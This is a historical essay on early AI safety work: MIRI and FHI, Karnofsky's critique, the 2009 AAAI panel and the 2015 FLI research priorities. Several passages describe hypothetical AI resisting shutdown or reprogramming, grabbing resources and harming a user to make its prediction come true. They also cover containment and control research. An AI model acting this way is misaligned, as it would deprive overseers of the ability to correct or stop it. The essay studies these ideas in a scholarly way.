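Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, and they meant to build advanced AI rather than warn about it. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky thought the first machine able to improve itself might quickly gain almost unlimited physical power, so he wanted that machine to be benevolent.

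The institute changed its stated purpose in 2007 and moved towards studying the dangers, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when it stopped trying to hasten advanced AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013; Burden and colleagues say 2012. Yudkowsky had still not given up on doing the job himself. In October 2013 he told a group of critics that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it", according to a transcript from MIRI (2014).

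Nick Bostrom opened FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, who also funded the Oxford school that housed it. FHI's first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its researchers. AI became a main research topic only around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

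The surviving financial figures are incomplete. Sandberg gives FHI's income, and *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, by the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky (2012), gives SI's budget for one year.

| Period | Organisation | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|
| First years from 2005 | FHI | A director and three paid researchers |
| 2006–2012 | FHI | £1.3 million from the Martin School |
| 2009 | Singularity Institute | Budget of $541,080 |
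| 2012–2014 | FHI | £1.2 million from the Martin School and £225,000 from a private donor |
| 2013–2016 | FHI | £0.9 million from the insurer Amlin |

FHI's funding covered all its research subjects, and its first grant was only about £200,000 a year. Amlin was paying for research on the risk models that insurers share. Sandberg quotes a complaint from FHI that it had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to get them. The Singularity Institute relied on private donors, especially the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. By 2014 the two organisations together spent about $1.75 million on AI safety, and the share spent by the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, was still less than twice its 2009 budget.

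### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. He thought that nobody could build one by giving a powerful machine a simple measure of human welfare to maximise. MIRI's (2014) summary of the October 2013 meeting includes one of his examples, in which a machine that maximises the number of smiling faces, as a stand-in for happiness, ends up covering the universe with them. Smiles are a fair guide to happiness while the machine can only do ordinary things, such as telling jokes, but not once it can manufacture faces.

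In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) defended the premise behind such examples, that human values are complex and hard to specify. They drew on thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroeconomics.

Yudkowsky's proposed solution was "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. Programmers would not have to write down human values, but they would still have to define whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them. Burden and colleagues add that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement is enough. He meant the proposal as a design philosophy, so it gave other researchers no algorithm to test. Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, a less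 ambitious project, had existed since 2000.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's synthesis

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that machines with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it chooses whatever action best serves that goal. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because once off it would make no more paperclips. It has a reason to acquire energy, materials and computing power, because with more of them it could make more paperclips. It also has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to make staples, because it judges the change by its current goal and can predict that fewer paperclips would result. The same reasoning works for almost any other goal.

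The machine in this argument has no survival instinct. Its self-preservation is what Arthur Samuel called a "subsidiary intention", though the programmer didn't foresee it.

Omohundro's argument shows only that a machine would have a reason to protect itself. The machine won't act on that reason unless it can represent being switched off and do something about it. A chess program can do neither, since its only actions are chess moves. Karnofsky objected that Omohundro had assumed the main point by defining an AI as something with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Burden and colleagues note that people have general intelligence without obviously maximising anything.

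Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined Omohundro's argument, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence, with several others. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, is compatible with any goal, so a brilliant machine need not have kind or even sensible aims. Bostrom added that a machine may satisfy the letter of its instructions in a way nobody wanted, a problem Wiener had raised, and that a machine far cleverer than people could prevent them from correcting the mistake.

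Asking the paperclip machine for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would not by itself make it safe. The machine can never be completely sure that it counted correctly, and each recount makes success slightly more probable, so it keeps counting and has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment. A designer could tell it to stop once it is 99% sure. With enough such corrections the task might become safe, but it is a trivial task, and the designer has to think of the corrections before starting a machine that has a reason to resist them.

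The book drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and brought these ideas to a wide audience. However, its case for catastrophe requires several assumptions to all be true, including that machines will pursue goals single-mindedly and that one of them will become powerful before people have learned from weaker ones, so AI researchers could accept the orthogonality thesis and still doubt they had a problem to work on.

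### Why so little of this reached computer scientists

Few of these ideas appeared where machine learning researchers would come across them. Yudkowsky wrote mostly online, first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that FHI helped start in 2006, and then on the forum *Less Wrong*. In 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson had a long debate about how suddenly an intelligence explosion might happen, in blog posts that only later became a book. FHI published far more in journals, but Bostrom's 2012 paper on orthogonality and instrumental convergence appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal.

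Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's director in November 2011, acknowledged in a comment below Karnofsky's critique that before September 2011 the institute had produced very few peer-reviewed papers and had no list of the research problems it was working on. Anyone who wanted the basics in plain language had to read an academic book chapter or more than a million words of Yudkowsky's blog posts. The institute had not even written up its theory of decision-making, which Muehlhauser called its major technical breakthrough, in a form most researchers could follow.

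The style also put some readers off. When Yudkowsky explained his case to the economist Bryan Caplan, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but said the rest of the first point was too "jargony" for him to tell whether he agreed. A journalist who had interviewed Yudkowsky noted "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing, but considered it part of the charm (Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*).

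MIRI's choice of problems created another barrier. In 2013 it turned from strategy and community-building to technical research, most of it in mathematical logic. One project concerned how a system could assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. This was a year after AlexNet's victory, and Muehlhauser told the October 2013 meeting that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But he and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such a system safe afterwards. Muehlhauser offered an imperfect analogy with autopilot software, which engineers design for safety from the start. Yudkowsky thought the task was harder than writing software for a space shuttle.

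Yudkowsky worried mainly that tests would not predict how a superintelligent machine would behave in the real world. If a machine behaves well in 10,000 simulated trials, researchers can estimate how it will probably behave in another trial of the same kind. But its first act in the real world takes place under different conditions, and a superintelligent machine would have options there that it never had in testing. A machine that rewrites its own code also risks a permanent error with every rewrite. He therefore wanted something closer to proof.

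Two of the critics at the meeting disagreed. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher there, doubted that a system built from opaque neural networks would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was right about what a statistical guarantee covers, but a proof also holds only where its assumptions do, as Weld and Etzioni's softbot showed. His argument was therefore a better reason to distrust testing than to expect logic to replace it.

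MIRI also wasn't trying very hard to win over the people building AI. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to another project decades later. He wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves. Muehlhauser did want to reach academics, and said they were more receptive to technical papers than to strategy.

### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In GiveWell (2010), he wrote that he didn't consider the Singularity Institute a strong choice for donors but planned to attend its annual conference and learn more. In May 2012 he published his reasons on *Less Wrong*, a site the institute's supporters read. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he advised people not to fund the institute.

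One of Karnofsky's objections was that a Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the argument for its safety, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He cited cryptography, where people still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and shows the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver into taking it. Karnofsky complained that the institute had published almost nothing on why advanced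 AI would have to be an agent.

He also thought the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised tools might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory of Friendliness would be useless. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet.

Karnofsky judged the organisation more harshly. It had few impressive endorsements and published little for its size, and its staff spent much of their time on other things, such as teaching people to be more rational. He suspected that when outsiders rejected its arguments, the institute often blamed their reasoning instead of re-examining its own.

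Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, conceded most of the criticism of the organisation. He listed about twenty reforms, from bookkeeping to a strategic plan, and said many came directly from a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he called the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in June 2012, arguing that a tool still has to choose what to tell people and that this choice depends on a score. In an example he took from a reader's comment, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program, which scores well if its predictions come true, replies that he will soon die of it. The patient kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people can't check every plan. If a program recommends a strand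 of DNA as a way to produce a cure for cancer, they may have to trust the recommendation without checking it.

This is a strong reply when people can't judge the plan, and Samuel's checkers program had already shown how soon that can happen. A badly chosen P gives a bad plan in both of Karnofsky's versions, but the reply is weaker when people can see the mistake, as a driver can when a route goes through a lake. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. That is a reason to worry about agents, but it doesn't show that the institute's research would help, since a reckless seventh team might ignore that research.

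Holden Karnofsky's critique became the most upvoted article in the history of *Less Wrong*, according to the Alignment Forum's page about him. He later ran Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017.

### Did the outsiders help or hinder?

Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes early AI safety as "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists". On a favourable reading, these people kept a neglected question alive until others took it up. Almost nobody else was working on it, and some of their ideas reached the field. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, where Bostrom's draft was already circulating. Tallinn recalled, in an exchange with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), that Moshe Looks of Google told AI developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".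 Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another FHI conference in 2013. By then his textbook had three and a half pages on Friendly AI and the risks of AI. None of this proves that Hassabis or Russell would otherwise have ignored the subject.

On an unfavourable reading, the outsiders' manner and assumptions made the question easier to dismiss. Steinhardt came close to saying so in a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He cared about AI safety, but one of the first things he had seen on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, which he disagreed with. He advised starting from badly engineered systems and society's growing reliance on them, and giving researchers a well-defined next problem. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but some people hadn't liked the approach because they feared it would lead researchers to work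 on things of little value.

Amodei's later career suggests that Steinhardt was at least partly right. At the October 2013 meeting, Amodei found failures like the universe of smiling faces implausible. Less than three years later he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot to illustrate badly chosen objectives. He may simply have changed his mind, but by then he clearly thought some version of the problem deserved a research programme.

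The unfavourable reading can't explain the neglect as a whole, though, because AI researchers had done little about Wiener's and Good's warnings decades before the Singularity Institute existed. Few people answered Weld and Etzioni either, though they were insiders. Muehlhauser also reported that most of the AI researchers he met had never studied his arguments, and so had not rejected them. A researcher might say that AI was 300 years away, admit to having read nothing on the question, and decline to spend time on it. Steinhardt thought this fairly reasonable, because researchers can usually see the next problem to work on without knowing how distant the goal is. If he was right, a more polished institute would have made little difference to them. However, Muehlhauser had an interest in telling the story this way, and people may also have left the arguments unread because of who was making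 them.

Referees' reports on papers that MIRI and FHI submitted to AI conferences before 2015 would help distinguish between the two readings. Complaints about jargon or missing experiments would suggest that presentation mattered, while a reviewer who thought the subject premature would probably have rejected a better-written paper too. Interviews with people who took up safety research soon after 2015 could show how many first learned of the problem through *Less Wrong* or *Superintelligence*, and how many had earlier avoided the field because of them.

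At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to do useful work on safety, and Yudkowsky thought it was hard. As a rough test, the three big machine learning conferences had nine safety papers in 2019, even though the subject by then had respectable advocates and much more money. That supports Yudkowsky's view, at least for the early years. The panel that AAAI convened in 2008 gives more direct evidence of what AI researchers thought of the outsiders, because its members discussed warnings like theirs among themselves.

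## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, asked a panel of leading AI researchers to consider where their field was heading and whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, summarised the panel's views in August 2009. Their summary is the clearest record from before 2015 of leading AI researchers deciding how much priority safety deserved. On the whole, the panel thought a disaster was unlikely and wanted the public to know that, but it also asked for some of the research that would help prevent one.

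Public alarm was one of Horvitz's reasons for acting. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said AI researchers would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement because of the "rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He compared the appeal of such ideas to that of the Rapture. He also said the panel was looking for ways to steer research away from a technological catastrophe, so he wanted it to do more than reassure people.

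### Members and meetings

AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. None worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI. The members included Sebastian Thrun, who went on to develop Google's driverless car, and Andrew Ng. Etzioni, Tambe and Spears had all published on agents that avoid harm, so the panel knew about AI safety research in the broad sense.

AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about losing control of machines, and to separate myths from "potential realities". It referred the panel to Good's intelligence explosion and to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularised the "singularity", the moment when machines smarter than people start changing the world too fast for anyone to predict. It also asked whether policies should constrain what autonomous systems do.

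The panel split into three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, led the one on the pace of AI and the control of machines. Milind Tambe led the one on disruptive advances, mainly in the shorter term, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in private on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

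Panel members presented highlights in July 2009 in a one-hour session at IJCAI, the field's oldest international conference. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists Tambe and Waltz among the speakers, but not McAllester.

### The interim report

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The chairs complained that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the opportunities and problems of systems people could actually build.

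McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also suggested that researchers teach the public about the benefits of AI and turn attention back to practical, shorter-term problems.

Members nevertheless agreed on the value of more research into understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. This is AI safety in the broad sense. It could also help with the narrow problem, since people who could establish everything a highly capable machine might do would be much better able to control it. Some members went further and wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion itself, to define the term, distinguish the forms an explosion might take, and study how likely and how dangerous each one was.

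Most of the other requests concerned systems that people might soon use. The panel wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and hand control back to a person more smoothly. It also discussed who should pay when an autonomous system does costly damage that nobody foresaw, and how people would respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

The panel also worried about computer viruses that might learn about their victims over a long period and then act in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but they reported a shared view that researchers should work on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". So the panel accepted that a danger could be worth studying before it appeared. It could reasonably have treated viruses differently from loss of control, because criminals already wrote viruses and had obvious uses for better ones,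 whereas a machine that escaped control would need abilities no machine had. Horvitz and Selman didn't draw this distinction, though.

### The missing argument for low likelihood

Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort but did not include it in the report. They gave no probability and no estimate of when machines might match people. They did not answer Omohundro's argument from the year before that machines with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off, or discuss Wiener's problem of a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal. Panel members may have discussed all this at Asilomar or answered questions about it at IJCAI, but people who had only the report could not have checked their reasoning.

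They also attributed the worry to lay people and science fiction writers. They named only one believer in a singularity, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected it to bring utopia. This made the opposing case look weaker than it was, since AAAI's own instructions to the panel had named Good, a statistician.

The recommendations also fit together poorly. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion and study how likely it was, they were in a poor position to assure the public that it was unlikely. People can be confident that an event is improbable without being able to estimate its probability, and different members may have wanted the research and the outreach. Even so, the panel was ready to tell the public that an explosion was unlikely before anyone had done the technical work.

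One of its leading members, McAllester, disagreed with that answer. In *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) recounted a conversation with McAllester, whose subgroup had examined the question. McAllester thought machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and certainly would one day. He expected that people would first find it easy to talk with computers, which they would notice when automated help lines became helpful. An "AI chain reaction" would follow, in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same again. This is Good's intelligence explosion, about which Horvitz and Selman had reported overall scepticism.

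Fortnow, who wasn't on the panel, did give a reason for doubt. He believed the singularity would never come because people have self-awareness and ways of reasoning that no computer can have. AI researchers would have been uncomfortable adopting this argument, since many of them hoped to build machines that could do whatever people do.

Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, told The New York Times that he had arrived at Asilomar optimistic about AI and sure that the predictions of people like Kurzweil were far off. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about how much personal data computers collect. That was one of the panel's shorter-term concerns, and he didn't say he had come to worry about control of AI.

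### The comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, came closest to giving a reason when they explained why they chose to meet at Asilomar. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes between organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments because they were worried about hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the research could continue. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism, and they also thought Asilomar "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They hoped to write something as crisp and easy to digest as the biologists' report.

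They insisted that the two cases were otherwise different. Biologists in 1975 had suddenly become able to alter genetic material and needed to respond urgently, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers called "somewhat disappointing".

Slow progress is a good reason not to halt experiments. Nobody in 2009 could have pointed to an AI experiment that was too dangerous to run, whereas the biologists knew which of their experiments worried them. It is a much weaker reason to think that people will never lose control, because slow progress mostly affects when a danger arrives. Good also claimed that progress would speed up once machines did the designing. Fifty years of slow work by people suggests that machines were not close to doing that, but it can't show what would happen once they did. In the same passage, Horvitz and Selman also described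 some acceleration: faster deployment of real applications, growing reliance on automation, and software toolkits that let people outside the research community use advanced methods.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, drew a different lesson from it. He told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before alarm and opposition become unshakable, as they had with genetically modified food. The panel's plans for outreach reflected similar thinking. The biologists had also restricted their own work because of a hazard that was possible but unproven. The interim report shows little sign of similar restraint, though Horvitz told the newspaper that some AI research might be conducted in a high-security laboratory.

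### No final report

The New York Times expected a report later in 2009, but only an interim report seems to have appeared. *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), reprinted in a book about the singularity, still stated that the final report "has not yet been issued". AAAI's page about the panel has the interim report, the slides from the IJCAI briefing and the newspaper article, but nothing later.

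The book's editors printed two replies. Itamar Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment that no breakthrough had come. He thought one might well come soon, and mentioned deep learning as a promising area. He argued that people should therefore ask now how long they would have before the resulting machines were beyond control, and warned that dismissing these scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, who was more content, agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and computers was valuable, and considered it the most important way to get a good outcome.

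Robin Hanson presumably used the reassuring half of the report when he debated Yudkowsky. A viewer's notes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* record that he cited an AAAI paper against alarmism.

The other half had little visible effect on technical work. The panel led Horvitz to plan a long-term study of AI's effects on society, which Stanford University took on in 2014. But neither AAAI nor the chairs mention a grant or a programme for the technical safety research that the panel had asked for. Researchers went on verifying software, but Farquhar's estimate of 2014 spending on AI safety in the narrow sense includes nothing outside MIRI and FHI, though he could have missed a small unfunded project. Looking back in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Selman was excited by the progress in technical safety research since the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which was held six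 years after Asilomar.

The discussion continued at conferences. At IJCAI in 2013, Stuart Russell chaired a session called "What If We Succeed?" The speakers included Thrun, Anders Sandberg of FHI and a former AAAI president. No one from FHI had been on the AAAI panel. Bryson, who also spoke, remembered about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" debate (*IJCAI 2013 Panel*, 2013).

### Selman on why researchers changed their minds

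In his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that members of the 2009 panel had wanted careful study but felt "no high urgency for immediate action". They had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The slides come from the Puerto Rico conference. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman on 4 January 2015 in a session with the same title as his slides, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk.

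He thought the main cause was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed planning, search and reinforcement learning on the assumption that someone or something would supply a description of the world, as Weld and Etzioni did for their softbot. But robots could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, Thrun's self-driving car of 2005, drove "blind", in Selman's word. Once a program could turn camera images into descriptions, researchers could apply decades of existing methods to the real world.

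Selman added that the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He also said he had never seen commercial interest in the field on such a scale. He still saw large gaps. For example, a computer told that a large ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam could not reliably work out that "it" meant the table.

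Selman's explanations all concern what machines could do and how much companies were investing in them. He mentioned no new argument about control, although Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the previous summer and Bostrom was speaking in the same session. This suggests that the scepticism of 2009 rested largely on the slow pace of AI. If panel members had had a separate reason to think capable machines would be easy to control, better image recognition would not have weakened it. Selman was speaking for himself, to an audience that had come to discuss the dangers of AI, and he offered no survey to support his "good fraction". But as a chair of the panel, he was well placed to know what its members had thought.

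Other members later described the panel as more worried and more far-sighted than it appears in the interim report. Harvard professor Barbara Grosz (2015) and Horvitz (2016) both summarised its findings in talks titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. They described differences of opinion about superintelligence and loss of control, where the report had "overall skepticism". Both listed a need to study the specification, robustness and control of systems, as well as surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities. Grosz gave deep learning as an example of such a surprise.

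McAllester's views confirm that there were differences, and Horvitz's remark about a high-security laboratory shows that he was already thinking about containment in 2009. The warning about a jump is harder to believe because the interim report contains nothing like it. Selman also wrote that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

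### Horvitz's plan for a hundred-year study

Horvitz wanted the exercise to be repeated. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to study the effects of AI to Stanford University, which accepted in June. According to Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015), he and his wife Mary paid for it. A standing committee would convene a new panel every five years. Four of the committee's first seven members had served on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Grosz, Mitchell and Alan Mackworth.

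Horvitz (2014) suggested 18 topics in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo setting out his hopes for the project. Under "safety and autonomy", he asked how people could specify and verify safe behaviour in machines that meet unforeseen situations, and whether a machine could recognise when it knew too little to act, and ask for help. He thought progress on these questions would also bear on fears of losing control of AI, which he listed as a separate topic. There he asked whether and how a superintelligence that acts against human wishes could arise, and what research would help people understand or prevent it.

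These were open questions, whereas in 2009 the panel had proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But Horvitz's expectations had changed less than the questions he was asking. He wrote that delays in putting useful AI into hospitals and cars would probably continue to matter more than the worries some people had voiced. He wanted studies of loss of control partly because they might calm people by showing that it couldn't happen, and he feared that public anxiety might slow or stop valuable research.

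A year later, Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, another panel member, made the case for research more clearly than the panel had. In an article quoted in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here's what researchers are doing*, they argued that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future".

The hundred-year study itself did little of that work. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) reports that the organisers had expected several years to prepare, but within months of the launch in December 2014 AI was entering daily life so quickly that they had to hurry. The study's first report, in September 2016, covered eight areas of life in a typical North American city, such as transport and health care. Its 17 authors concentrated on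 specialised systems and deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", a judgement about timing, as the 2009 panel's had largely been. They also recommended more money for research on how AI affects society. Two years later, Grosz and Stone still described general-purpose AI as science fiction.

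## The 2015 open letter, its research priorities and its grants

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought together leaders of the AI field and people who had spent years warning about highly capable AI. By July the meeting had led to an open letter, a list of research topics and 37 grants. The letter is the best known of these, but it committed its signers to very little.

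### The conference, the letter and Musk's gift

Seventy-nine people took part in the conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and Jaan Tallinn paid for it. The scientific committee included Russell, Horvitz, Selman and all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Unlike the AAAI panel, the conference included the outsiders. Bostrom gave a talk, and Yudkowsky joined a discussion with Shane Legg of DeepMind in a session that, according to the programme, was about whether "friendly AI" was possible.

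That session was one of five. The others covered a general overview, the economy, the route to human-level AI, and law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a speaker's remarks without permission, which presumably helped researchers who didn't want their names in sensational news stories about AI.

The institute released the letter on 11 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge group that had helped with the conference, reported over 70 signers that day in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). *AI Magazine*, published by AAAI, printed the Future of Life Institute's letter the following winter and listed the earliest signers in the order they had signed. Russell came first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman. Weld and Etzioni signed, 21 years after their own call to arms, and so did Omohundro,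 Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, are also on the list, though none of them is in the conference's group photograph.

On 15 January Elon Musk, who had spoken in San Juan and signed the letter, gave the institute $10 million for research, nearly six times what the world had spent on AI safety in the narrow sense in 2014. In the announcement, reprinted in Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said he agreed with the "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to subjects such as economics, law and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015).

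### What the priorities document asked for

The research topics were in a separate paper by Russell, Daniel Dewey of FHI and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president. They drafted it with help from people at the conference and divided it into short-term and long-term priorities.

The short-term half of the Future of Life Institute's priorities document starts with economics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and research on how people might live well without work. They suggested studying groups who had never needed jobs, such as ancient aristocrats and many citizens of Qatar.

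In its section on law and ethics, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asked who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. It said that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It also asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

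Computer science takes up the rest of the short-term half, under four headings that return in the long-term half.

To verify a system is to answer the question "Did I build the system right?" Researchers had already checked a complete operating-system kernel against a mathematical specification. AI systems are harder to verify because a robot acts in surroundings its designer only partly knows, and a learning program changes after its designer has finished. So one research question was how to prove that a learning agent will meet its specification in realistic conditions, when the known guarantees need impractically large amounts of data. A partial answer might be to prove only that the agent acts correctly given what it knows.

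In the long term, a machine might rewrite itself many times, adopting a new version only if it can prove that version is safe. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the old one has to show that those proofs can be trusted. But the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. The machine therefore has no straightforward way to show that a successor can be trusted if it reasons the same way, and nobody knew whether this problem could be solved.

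Validity concerns a different question, "Did I build the right system?" A verification theorem shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour will satisfy requirements ψ. The system can still do harm if φ is false in reality, or if ψ isn't what people want. The document takes an example of the second failure from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. It has the same fault as the bicycle program that rode in circles. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof could have caught the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

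Russell, Dewey and Tegmark doubted that anyone could write down the requirements for more capable machines. They pointed out that nobody could turn even a body of law into a formula for a machine to maximise, and that a literal version would be bad because lawyers rely on judges to interpret the law sensibly. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one alternative. They also asked whether a concept a machine learned from ordinary examples would still match people's concept in situations unlike those examples. Machine learning researchers could test this version of the worry behind Yudkowsky's universe of smiling faces.

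Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating a system. The short-term topics are mostly bugs that attackers exploit and the use of machine learning to detect intruders. They don't include attacks that fool a learned classifier, although spam researchers had studied these for a decade. The long-term question is about attacks from inside, and whether people can build a container that holds an AI system when they can't be sure how it will behave. The document suggests designing the system and its container together, so that engineers can take account of the system's known weaknesses.

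Research on control is for cases where the other precautions have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In the short term, an engineer might study when and how a self-driving car should hand over to its driver. In the long term, the document recommends research on a utility function or decision procedure that removes the reason Omohundro had found for machines to resist being switched off. It also proposes experiments on simple systems that acquire resources, and studies of whether a machine that gives little weight to the distant future would acquire fewer.

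The outsiders strongly influenced this half, which cites Bostrom's book and at least six technical reports that MIRI produced in 2014. It also quotes the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and the panel's call for research, but leaves out the plan to reassure the public.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark justified the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and a modest amount of research is likewise worth funding if the chance that machines will surpass people is more than negligible. They thought few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, given experts' poor record of prediction. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

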